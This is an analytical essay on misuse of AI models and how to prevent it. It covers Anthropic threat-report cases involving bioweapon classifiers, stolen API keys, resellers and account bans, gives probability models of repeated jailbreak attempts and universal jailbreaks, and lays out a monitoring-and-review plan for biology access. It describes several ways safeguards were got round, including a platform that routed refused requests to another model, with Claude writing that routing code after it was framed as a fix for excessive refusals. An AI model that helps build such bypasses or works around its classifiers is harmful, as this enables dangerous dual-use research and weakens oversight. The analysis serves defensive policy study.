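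The spies used AI at every stage of their work, including rebuilding their malware whenever security software detected it. In November 2025, Anthropic had reported that a suspected state-sponsored group was using Claude in a similar way to carry out autonomous attacks. By September 2026, every type of attacker it investigated had adopted the approach, including people working alone. They used familiar methods, such as logging in with stolen passwords or exploiting outdated software, which AI made faster and cheaper.

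### Classifiers in the biology cases

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would help the chikungunya virus spread and evade the immune system. The virus causes fever and severe pain. Such work is gain-of-function research, a dual-use field in which scientists give an organism new or stronger properties. The application appeared to come from civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military institute.

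The classifier blocked every exchange about the application. Anthropic then investigated and traced the request to a platform that gave language model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developers had also set it up to use another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the later code for this because the developer described the task as a fix for excessive refusals. The research went ahead, and Claude later helped edit some of the results.

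In this case, the classifier withheld what it was supposed to withhold, but it protected only one company's model and did not stop the project.

Classifiers had a clearer effect on the bird flu researcher, who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how the virus adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so all of the exchanges were with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that they provided limited help, mostly clerical support with data analysis and study design. The company is judging its own product, but the estimate seems plausible for those models.

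Another grant application that got through was on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. A reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft all of it in about an hour. The researchers wanted to find out which genes help the virus disable the immune system, and to confirm that removing one of them weakened it. The classifier allowed this because weakening a virus is a reasonable goal, but the same findings would help someone who wanted to strengthen one. Two other researchers redesigned toxins with little interference. Anthropic had built its classifier to keep novices from reproducing known weapons, and these were experts working on new molecules.

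Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, so the biology cases fit the definition of misuse only loosely. The scientists, or the services they used, got around the company's restrictions on where people can use Claude, and one researcher told Claude to keep the identities of the toxins vague in progress reports. That is suspicious, but people also hide their location to use a good research tool that isn't sold in their country. Anthropic judged the chikungunya work worrying partly because of the institute's military connection. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, on this general problem. He thinks companies are in an uncomfortable position when they make value judgements for a whole society without democratic oversight.

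### What a ban achieves

The engineers in Yemen were working on a guided rocket and two longer-range missile projects. They used Claude in place of human software engineers. Safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. Within hours of the rocket test, they returned to Claude to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned their accounts, but by then they had built simulation software that runs offline without Claude.

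Claude refused nine out of ten of the Iranian developer's openly malicious requests, but the developer still ended up with software that recorded what victims typed and copied what was on their screens, because most of the work looked like ordinary programming. Openly malicious requests are the easiest to refuse, so a high refusal rate on them is weak evidence of how Claude handles the rest.

Large organisations can get around bans by switching to other accounts. Anthropic says that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's reasoning on a huge scale. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 of these accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Copying a model is a different problem from misuse, but a criminal group with enough spare accounts could get around a ban in the same way.

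Some operations failed, or mostly failed, for reasons that had little to do with Anthropic. The rocket seems not to have worked. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. Most of the ones Anthropic identified attracted hardly any readers. Anthropic says it caught this operation before it could build an audience, but also that influence operations often fail to reach real people. We can't tell how many readers the sites would have found if Anthropic hadn't intervened.

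The propagandist in the Central African Republic aired the material on an established radio station, which already had an audience. Claude refused the worst request, to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them, but the propagandist switched to claims from anonymous sources and carried on. Anthropic first identified the operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group behind the station. Outsiders could hear the broadcasts and trace who paid for them, while Anthropic mostly saw what appeared to be a local journalist writing scripts.

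### Would checking identities have changed the result?

A check at sign-up would not have stopped the French-speaking hacker, who ran the whole campaign for a month on stolen API keys. These are codes that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. The accounts belonged to genuine customers who could have passed any check. Members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data for ransom, similarly used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Letting customers connect only from approved internet addresses, as OpenAI requires for some users of GPT-6 Cyber, would defend against this better than asking for a passport.

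Identity checks can also miss people who reach the model through a reseller. The virologists' platform, the service behind the orthopoxvirus application and the dating-app company all used intermediaries. If Anthropic had checked the identity of everyone who opened an account, it would have learned something about the reseller but perhaps nothing about the person using the model. The reseller's customers would need to be checked too, and a reseller whose business depends on avoiding Anthropic's rules won't check them honestly. Anthropic would have to use monitoring to find such resellers and then cut them off.

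Some attackers are also good at pretending to be someone else. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a fraudulent employment scheme from North Korea, and people who can deceive an employer about who they are could probably deceive an AI company too. In the 2026 cases, a Russian-speaking criminal group had automated ways to get past identity checks on financial exchanges and online marketplaces. It also took over sessions in which victims had just verified their identities.

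Identity checks look more useful against people who made little effort. The bird flu researcher signed up with an automatically generated username, and the Iranian developer used free accounts spread over 16 organisations. Requiring a verified identity for each account would have made this much more tedious. But the usefulness of identity checks also depends on what they verify. The bird flu researcher seems to have worked at a credible institution, probably with access to real virus samples, and might have qualified for the kind of credential that Wybitul proposes for virology. Turning this person away would mean distrusting the institution or its government, which is a political judgement that a biosafety certificate doesn't cover.

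The strongest evidence for restricting access is the same Russian-speaking group's failure to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days with similar methods, and tried more than a dozen routes to the model. Anthropic also found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models during the period, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities.

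That second finding is harder to interpret. Perhaps the safeguards on Fable 5 and the vetting for Mythos 5 worked. But Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of the nine months that Anthropic covers, and careful operations take time to uncover. Attackers may also not have needed Fable 5, since older models were evidently good enough to break into dozens of organisations.

Anthropic concludes from the biology cases that classifiers can't be the only safeguard for advanced research. It thinks it can safely offer its most powerful biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users, with classifiers still guarding the most dangerous material. It also wants to keep request records, because the virologists' platform hid its content by using a service that kept no records. I find no case in the table that contradicts this, but several suggest that a trusted-user programme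 would need to protect accounts from theft and exclude resellers it can't inspect.

### What threat reports leave out

Threat reports cover only the people companies caught. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, a much larger sample with the same limitation. If skilled attackers are better at avoiding detection, both sources will make attackers look less skilled than they are.

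Successful deterrence is also missing from threat reports. Someone who gives up after one refusal probably won't appear in a report, and someone who never signs up because of an identity check leaves no record. But monitoring and bans produce a case file each time they work. Counting how often each measure appears in threat reports would therefore make monitoring look better than refusals or identity checks, even if monitoring prevented less misuse.

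A company also can't see what people do after they stop using its models. The virologists' platform moved some of its requests to other models, and a Chinese researcher who used Claude to build software for targeting air defences was already running another model on an internal network. Anthropic shares information with other AI companies, which may help them catch people who move to a competitor, but not people who run a model themselves.

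In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel, who directs the organisation's work on biological policy, finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the attempts it describes. He thinks we should neither dismiss the findings nor overreact to them. That is sensible, but the success rate is less encouraging than it sounds, because a report on disrupted operations leaves out any that were not disrupted. In the chikungunya case, the disruption also lasted only a few days.

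People outside AI companies sometimes find misuse that the companies have missed or not disclosed. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. They said the group had used leading AI models since 2023 to improve its weapons and tactics and to study failed attacks. These accounts rely on memory, and it is hard to know how much the models contributed. But if they are broadly right, the group used AI models for years, and the public learned about it through interviews.

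Independent discoveries like this could help to estimate how much companies miss. Suppose outsiders find *n* operations on their own, and a company had already caught *m* of them. If the two searches are independent, the company's detection rate is roughly:

$$\frac{m}{n}$$

For example, if outsiders find 10 operations and the company had already caught four of them, it is detecting about 40% of operations. If it has caught 40 in total, there were probably around 100. The real detection rate would tend to be lower, because careless operations are easier for everyone to find. Companies could make this calculation possible by telling outside investigators which of their discoveries were already known.

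Anthropic has published one less selective figure. The company searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have had dangerous uses. More searches like this, covering a whole category of users, would be more informative than another collection of striking cases.

### Predicting the first major attack

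None of the cases in the table came close to a mass-casualty attack. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack by cyber, biological or chemical means. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work backwards to the likely causes. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

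In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), computer scientist Stephen Casper explained some of the reasoning behind a paper he co-authored. The paper counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper thinks credible risks could arrive within months or a year or two, if they aren't here already.

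He expects a very large attack to come from an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He thinks developers of closed models already have good tools, and that a company using all of them can make its model very secure without much difficulty. The important choices for these developers are therefore whether to filter biological data, train thoroughly against jailbreaks, check requests and answers, and watch for suspicious users. They also have to accept a somewhat less useful model.

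An attack through a poorly protected closed model would support the institutional view of misuse, while an attack through a model with the full set of safeguards would support the engineering view. An attack with an open model would be harder to classify, because either better protection inside the weights or a decision not to publish them might have prevented it.

Casper may be too optimistic about closed models, since the GAO's investigators got usable attack plans from all four chatbots they tested. He also suggests monitoring ChatGPT users and restricting those who ask more than one or two questions about biological hazards. This would affect many honest people, including students, doctors and worried parents, unless the company could recognise them.

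Distributors matter mainly for open models. Casper says that anyone can find about 15,000 models on Hugging Face that users have modified so that they shouldn't refuse harmful requests. The site could remove them, which would at least inconvenience people who can't modify a model themselves. He thinks governments should try to make catastrophic incidents rarer and easier to withstand. He expected an open model to match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, so preparing to withstand attacks may be urgent.

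CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects a more gradual change, in which extremists use AI as it becomes part of everyday software. It considers propaganda and recruitment likely to be among the most important uses. Boko Haram's experience fits this prediction fairly well. If a group uses AI to make each of its attacks slightly deadlier, the total harm could be large even though no single attack meets the Belfer paper's definition, and investigators may never work out which deaths to attribute to AI.

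## Is misuse mainly an engineering problem or an institutional one?

In most of the cases Anthropic described, misuse continued because more than one thing went wrong. For example, a filter might let through a request it should have blocked, and then a banned user might open another account. People who see misuse as an engineering problem would start with the filter, and those who see it as an institutional one would start with the account. A simple formula helps compare the two approaches.

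### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt gets past a model's safeguards with probability *p*, the provider bans an account after *k* attempts, and an attacker can open *m* accounts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^{km}$$

The numbers in the table are invented to illustrate how this works.

| Situation | Chance per attempt (*p*) | Attempts before a ban (*k*) | Accounts (*m*) | Chance of success |
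|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account | 0.1% | 20 | 1 | 2% |
| Fifty accounts | 0.1% | 20 | 50 | 63% |
| Fifty accounts, better filter | 0.05% | 20 | 50 | 39% |
| Fifty accounts, faster bans | 0.1% | 10 | 50 | 39% |
| Half as many accounts | 0.1% | 20 | 25 | 39% |
| All three improvements | 0.05% | 10 | 25 | 12% |

When *p* is small, halving any of the three numbers has almost the same effect, because the formula is close to 1 − *e*^(−*pkm*), which depends only on their product. Better classifiers reduce *p*, and identity checks reduce *m*, because a person can obtain only so many convincing identities. Reducing *k* takes both engineering and institutional work, since a company needs software to spot suspicious accounts and staff with the authority to close them.

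The choice therefore depends mostly on cost. Research on a better classifier costs about the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, although running it costs more as traffic grows. An identity check costs just under $2 per customer, by the figure Wybitul cites, so checking a thousand security firms costs less than $2,000, while checking a hundred million chatbot users could cost nearly $200 million and would drive some of them away. This may be why OpenAI vets the members of Daybreak but gives everyone else its standard safeguards.

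Halving one of the numbers helps much less when the attacker is already very likely to succeed. The *International AI Safety Report* gives figures in which sophisticated attackers succeeded half the time when they had ten attempts. With twenty, they would succeed about three quarters of the time. They would usually need only one account, so limiting people to one would achieve little.

A very good classifier, by contrast, can still fail if an attacker has enough accounts. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final version of Anthropic's improved classifiers. If that were the true rate, an attacker with fifty accounts would have about a 0.5% chance of finding one, but an attacker with 24,000, the number of fraudulent accounts Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies, would have about a 90% chance. One vulnerability is weak evidence for a rate, and the account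 figure comes from a different problem, but the calculation suggests that neither approach is worth much unless the other is reasonably good.

### Where the formula breaks down

Real attempts are not independent. The most serious exception is a shared universal jailbreak, because it can work for everyone who has it, on the first attempt and from any account. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding one. Someone with a single account then has about a 12% chance of success instead of 2%, and no identity check can bring that chance below 10%. To lower it further, the company has to repair the safeguard or withdraw the model. In its risk report, Anthropic treats publicly known universal jailbreaks as a separate threat.

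Dependence can also work against attackers. Suppose half of them have a method that works 0.2% of the time and the rest have one that never works. The average success rate is still 0.1%, but with fifty accounts each, only about 43% of attackers succeed, because half gain nothing from repeated attempts.

A stolen credential can bypass the safeguards altogether. Anthropic exempts some users from the output restrictions imposed by its classifiers for biological and chemical weapons. If an attacker has one ordinary account and a 5% chance of getting into an exempt one, the overall chance of success is about 7%, and improving the classifier would not reduce the 5% chance of getting into the exempt account.

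A safeguard can fail without any theft or attack if the company doesn't run it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. The company first deployed models with bioweapon classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. This was a failure of management, and better research on classifiers would not have prevented it.

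The formula also assumes there is only one provider. Suppose three companies have safeguards that fail once in 10,000 attempts and a fourth has safeguards that fail once in 100. An attacker with 20 attempts has a 0.2% chance of getting past the safeguards at any one of the first three companies and an 18% chance at the fourth. Making the first three companies' safeguards ten times less likely to fail would leave the attacker's best chance at 18%, unless the fourth company's model is too weak to be useful.

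### One attacker among a million users

Detection is also difficult because attackers are rare. Suppose a provider has a million users, one of whom is planning an attack, and its monitoring wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It will flag about 1,000 innocent people and, at best, one attacker. Banning everyone it flags would be unfair to nearly all of them, and investigators who looked at each case would spend most of their time on innocent people such as students, novelists and scientists.

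Identity information gives the investigators a second kind of evidence. Suppose the attacker gave a false employer, and so did 5% of the innocent people flagged, perhaps for privacy. Reviewing the accounts with false employers first would cut the initial list from 1,001 people to about 51. A false employer is still far too weak a basis for accusing anyone, but a small team could review 51 accounts in a week. An attacker with a convincing employer would escape this check.

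The provider could also ask for identification only from people it has flagged. At $2 each, that would cost about $2,000 instead of $2 million, and most users would never have to show a passport. Innocent people could quickly clear themselves, while the attacker would have to produce a false identity or abandon the account. A classifier would have to decide whom to ask, so this isn't really an alternative to technical safeguards.

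Identity checks also make it easier to see what one person has done over several months or through several accounts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, March 2024) that an account with hundreds of queries is much easier to judge than a single query. Analysts may even have the attack itself as evidence, such as a disinformation campaign that used text from the model.

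But repeated flags can mislead investigators too, since a virologist may trigger the same filter every week for good reasons. Checking where the person works would explain the flags and spare most virologists a lot of trouble, but it would probably also have cleared Bruce Ivins, the Army researcher who the FBI concluded had mailed the 2001 anthrax letters. Anderljung and Hazell think monitoring that targets persistent offenders might barely affect anyone else if the classification is reliable enough. That reliability is hard to achieve when attackers are this rare.

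### How much does the model help?

In the formula, success means only that the attacker gets an answer. The resulting harm depends on how much uplift the answer provides, so blocking an answer that provides none prevents no harm, however little the blocking costs the company.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* analyzes nine attack scenarios and distinguishes three forms of uplift. Roughly, AI can make an attack more likely to succeed (efficacy uplift), let attackers launch more attacks (volume uplift) or put different targets within reach (target uplift). These effects multiply. If AI makes each attack 1.5 times as likely to succeed, doubles the number of attacks and doubles the damage from a typical target, expected harm is six times as high. Controlled trials usually measure only efficacy uplift.

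The largest public trial in a biology laboratory found that AI gave novices little benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model how someone would produce a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

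This result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The researchers planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 1.4 is right, perfect safeguards would have reduced these novices' success on such a task by a little under a third. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

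The results for work at a computer are very different. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on difficult biology problems as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't using the models as well as they could have. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses, despite the safeguards.

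One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work takes manual skill that people can't learn from text. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. But a reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), attributes part of the failure to bad advice. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials before they began the hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having done so. According to their notebooks, only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

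That would put success at the hands-on step as high as 41%, though people who chose correctly may also have been better at everything else. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. If so, a new trial could find more uplift even if manual skill is no easier to teach.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many test questions no longer distinguish well between models, but that recent models have improved most on difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. In September, the broadcaster WDBO quoted an Anthropic report in which the company said it could no longer give an earlier assurance about its models and known biological weapons because the evidence was "no longer certain".

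A laboratory trial with current models would be more useful than further argument about the old one, but such trials are difficult partly for institutional reasons. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, writes that in-depth studies like this often don't fit commercial release cycles. Participants in the 2025 trial finished in August, and the results came out the following February. A company that waited that long before every release would fall behind competitors that didn't, so someone else may have to pay for the trials or require them.

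### Measuring safeguards in days

Companies also need a way to combine evidence about uplift with evidence about safeguards. One method is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary company. The case concerns a novice with less than $30,000 who would need more than two weeks of work to cause large-scale harm. The company's safeguards include refusal training, classifiers, bans and identity checks, and it buys jailbreaks on the black market when they become cheap enough for a novice.

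The company hires testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long they take. It doesn't actually ban the testers' accounts, because that would slow down the research. Instead, it adds the time that a real attacker would lose to each ban, which it estimates by having a separate team look for ways around the identity checks. If *t* is how long a project would take with an unprotected model and *d* is the time spent getting past the safeguards, then:

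$$p_{\text{protected}}(t + d) = p_{\text{unprotected}}(t)$$

Here *p* is the attacker's chance of causing the harm after a given amount of time. If a project would take 40 days and the safeguards add 60, the attacker needs 100 days to reach the chance of success that an unprotected model would have given after 40. Many people would give up before then. The company estimates how many attempts people make each year (*a*), the damage from a successful one (*D*), and the distribution of how long people persist (*f*(*t*)). The added risk from releasing the model is:

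$$aD\int_0^\infty \left[p_{\text{protected}}(t) - p_{\text{no AI}}(t)\right] f(t)\,dt$$

This measures technical safeguards and access governance in the same unit. A classifier that delays an attacker by 30 days is worth as much as an identity check that does the same, so the company can choose whichever costs less. It also makes uplift explicit, because the integral subtracts the chance of success attackers would have had anyway.

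Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level, because novices still have work to do after getting the answers. The company promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month, well before that point.

They call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Its most doubtful assumption is probably that a jailbreak doesn't change the number of people who attempt an attack. News that a dangerous AI model had lost its safeguards could easily attract more attackers. The method also doesn't suit harms that take only a few requests or a few hours, such as some cyberattacks.

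The safety case also depends on the company keeping its safeguards on. Its main evidence for this is the company's own commitments and a judgement that nobody outside seems able and motivated to remove the safeguards. Anthropic's eleven months without classifiers on contractor traffic suggest that this part of the argument needs much closer inspection. An outside auditor could use existing technology to check that the safeguards stay on.

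Companies would also have to agree on how much risk is acceptable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes measuring misuse risk by expected harm, separating the harm AI adds from the harm that would occur without it. The measure accounts for how a company releases a model, so a model that is acceptable behind a controlled interface could be unacceptable as a download. A regulator could apply a limit like this to every company, although the estimates behind it would be as uncertain as those in the safety case.

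### Arguments for the institutional view

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model usually lacks the information it would need to prevent misuse. Their example is phishing emails, which trick people into opening a dangerous link or attachment. The email might be an ordinary note about a deadline, while the danger is in the web page behind the link, which isn't shown to the model. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Similarly, a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

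This is a strong argument against expecting refusal training or classifiers to stop every kind of misuse, but a weaker one for access governance. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly want defences where attackers use the output, such as email scanners that block dangerous links. An identity check wouldn't reveal the web page either, though it might help investigators find the sender later. Anderljung and Hazell also prefer measures that act later, where those are good enough.

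*A Weak First Lock*, a Homeland Security News Wire article about the GAO's covert test of four chatbots, argues that how much a chatbot's failure matters depends on the defences behind it, most of which are unfinished. DNA screening, for example, would be a major obstacle for someone who had obtained a plan from a chatbot, but many suppliers have shipped orders they should have stopped.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's judgements are also out of date. In 2024 they cited an analysis that found open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but open models can now turn security fixes into working attacks. Their advice to compare each model with what attackers already have is still sensible, but the comparison now gives a different result.

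Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should not produce for any purpose. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies more broadly that some interventions make sense in the model and others in the system or its setting, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. That seems right. A filter for help with dangerous pathogens affects few legitimate users and can withhold help that is hard to find elsewhere, whereas filtering persuasive emails would annoy almost everyone and block only what a competent writer can produce in ten minutes.

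The second argument for the institutional view is that companies invest too little in safeguards unless someone makes them invest more. A company pays for its own classifier, while most of the harm from misuse falls on other people. The test results in FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) are consistent with this. Expert-guided attacks found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in the newer Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

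The improvement in biology suggests that SpaceXAI can make progress when it concentrates on a field, though the test doesn't show whether the company neglected the other fields or tried to protect them and failed. Anthropic and OpenAI built expensive safeguards before any law required them, perhaps because they feared a scandal or wanted to sell to cautious customers. So companies don't always underinvest in safeguards, but attackers can pick the least careful company.

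### Arguments for the engineering view

A rule has no effect unless someone can carry it out. The June 2026 directive shut out Americans as well as foreigners because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality. Tiered access also depends on technology, because a credential is useful only if a classifier can recognise the requests the credential is meant to unlock. A court that wants to hold a company liable needs reliable records of the model's responses to the attacker.

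Enforcing rules also requires measurement. A law could require "adequate" protection against jailbreaks, but companies and governments have only begun to agree on how to rate a jailbreak. Until they have a reliable scale, an inspector may have little choice but to accept the company's account or hire people to attack the model.

Engineers can also move much faster than legislators. Anthropic trained a classifier against Amazon's bypass in less than three weeks, while none of the bills proposed after that episode had become law by December. Even the GAO's test, which needed no legislation, was slow to reach the public. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the auditors chose the platforms most popular in April 2026, dated their report 16 October and published it on 18 November. By then the companies had newer models.

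Governments can act quickly when they skip the usual procedure, as the Commerce Department did when it issued its directive within a day or so of hearing about the bypass. The resulting restriction reached far more people than intended. A law written in advance could permit fast action and still require evidence, reasons and a right of appeal. It could also impose duties that aren't tied to particular jailbreaks, such as running independent tests or keeping safeguards switched on for contractors, which would stay useful after the models and the attacks had changed.

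### Which view fits the evidence

Misuse of models that companies run on their own servers is currently somewhat more of an institutional problem than an engineering one. The companies with the weakest safeguards could adopt defences that are already well known. At the companies with the strongest safeguards, several of the clearest failures involved stolen keys, resellers or classifiers that nobody had switched on, and even much better classifiers would not eliminate these problems.

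The GAO's results are the best evidence against this judgement. All four chatbots refused at first and then complied, so even companies with good safeguards in some areas had inadequate ones in others. Cybersecurity also remains an unsolved technical problem, because defenders and attackers make many of the same requests. If skilled attackers regularly found universal jailbreaks for the best classifiers, the engineering view would look considerably stronger.

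Open-weight models are a much harder engineering problem. A government can forbid their release, but offering their benefits without the dangerous capabilities requires safeguards that survive modification, and nobody has shown that they can build those reliably for large models. Persuasion and simple fraud fit neither view well. The requests look ordinary, the customers can too, and the most useful defences are probably in inboxes, banks and social media platforms.

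### Do access limits concentrate power?

Even if restricting access prevents misuse, it may create another danger, because whoever decides who can use the most capable models gains power over everyone else. A company could favour its partners, and a government could punish a company it dislikes or leave a critic off the approved list. Meanwhile, the developer keeps using its best model internally. If the public sees only weaker models, journalists, academics and legislators also know less about what is coming and have less time to prepare.

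Defenders of access limits can reply that the limits don't have to cover much. Wybitul estimated that checks on every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. This reply works well for biology but is less convincing for cybersecurity, where the restricted requests are part of many people's daily work and a firm with full access can sell a service that its competitors can't.

The limits can also be temporary. A provider could give defenders early access and open the model to everyone after a fixed period, unless it can show that the danger remains. Open models already impose something like a deadline, since they have been catching up with closed ones within months. This makes access limits less effective against misuse, but it also prevents a company from keeping a capability to itself for long. A government that banned powerful open models would remove this protection, so it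 would need much stronger rules about who gets access to the closed ones.

Wider access may do less to spread power than its supporters hope, because running the best models on a large scale takes a lot of computing power. If a small charity and a technology giant have the same model, but the giant can run a million copies, the charity is better off than it was but still has very little influence over the giant. Opening a model to everyone would not break up that kind of power, which is a task for competition law and public computing programmes.

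Technical safeguards concentrate power as well. When a company trains a model to refuse certain questions, it makes a rule for millions of people, usually without telling them exactly what the rule is or letting them appeal. A company that runs an access system can at least publish its criteria, explain rejections and let an independent body review them. OpenAI does not promise Daybreak applicants all of this, but nothing about tiered access prevents it from doing so.

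None of these replies deals with what companies do internally. A model too dangerous for the public could also be dangerous in the hands of a few thousand employees, or of an executive who wants an advantage over a rival. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act against internal use as well as release, but only after a finding of imminent catastrophe. Requiring companies to tell a regulator which unreleased models they are using, and for what, would be easier to justify earlier, and it would not take the models away from anyone.

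## Is technical talent what limits prevention?

Both technical safeguards and access rules need skilled people. Even if such people are scarce, they are the bottleneck only if adding more of them would reduce risk more than adding any other input. We can compare inputs as different as engineers and laws by how much risk each would remove for the same money or effort.

Suppose a company stops an attack only if a good enough safeguard exists, the company runs it on the right traffic, and somebody acts on the result. If the chances of these are 90%, 50% and 80%, the company stops 36% of attacks. Research that raised the 90% to 100% would increase that to 40%, while raising the 50% to 60% would increase it to 43%. So even if the company really can't hire enough researchers, it could gain more from running its existing safeguards on more of its traffic than from hiring them.

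The main candidates are:

| Input | What more of it would provide |
|---|---|
| Safeguards researchers | Methods that don't exist yet, such as durable protection for open-weight models |
| Engineers who deploy known methods | Classifiers and monitoring on every product |
| Companies' willingness to bear costs | Slower releases, higher running costs and more false positives |
| Official expertise | Regulators who can test a model and judge a company's claims |
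| Legal authority | Power to act on what the tests find |

### Managing misuse without an unbreakable model

Research talent would matter most if companies couldn't prevent catastrophic misuse until someone made models much harder to jailbreak. In 2024, some AI safety researchers argued that this isn't so for a model that runs on the company's own servers. They thought safeguards no more robust than those of GPT-4 or Claude 2 could be enough if the company made it hard for anyone to keep trying. For biological weapons, their plan went roughly as follows:

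1. The company removes virology and similar material from its main model's training data, then tests that the model really is weak in biology.
2. It trains a separate version on that material and charges perhaps five times as much for it, so that people use it only when they need to.
3. Customers for this version prove who they are, for example with a passport. This makes a second account hard to get and prosecution possible.
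4. Several different AI monitors look for weapons work and attempted jailbreaks, and human experts review whatever seems most suspicious.
5. The company permanently bans anyone the reviewers catch, and reports suspected weapons work to the police.

The monitors can be surprisingly poor. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 questions, and the experts can review only the most suspicious 0.1% of requests. If each dangerous question has just a 5% chance of ending up in that 0.1%, the chance of catching the attacker in time is:

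$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

With 200 such attackers, about one would still get through. The plan therefore requires the company to close the biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable if more than three police investigations are open.

The result depends heavily on how many questions an attacker needs. If 10 good answers were enough, the same monitors would catch the attacker only 40% of the time. An early objection to the plan was that a model with better-than-human skills might provide most of a weapon's design in a handful of answers. Such a model would also attract governments, which can currently hire human experts instead. This objection is more serious now than in 2024. The chances of detection aren't independent either, because someone who has fooled the monitors once can probably do it again. The plan tries to address this with varied monitors and a demanding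 test, in which experts who know roughly how the defences work try to make about 50 dangerous requests without getting caught.

Cybercrime needs a different plan, because a company can't remove programming from its main model. Many people already hack for a living, so the proposal treated AI mainly as cheap labour for them and assumed that serious damage would take a huge number of requests. It suggested that keeping malicious requests below 100,000 might keep damage below $100 million, based on a guess of $1,000 per request. Cheap monitors would check every request, people would review about 0.01% of them, and the company would require identity checks if its estimate of the damage became too high. The $1,000 figure may be too low now that AI agents can carry out much of a break-in themselves.

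If the biology plan works, it needs competent engineers and patient reviewers more than a research breakthrough. Suppose the biology service receives a million requests a day, 0.1% of them look suspicious, and a reviewer spends five minutes on each of those. That is about 83 hours of work a day, enough for ten to eleven full-time reviewers. They would need to know a lot of biology, but a large AI company could afford them.

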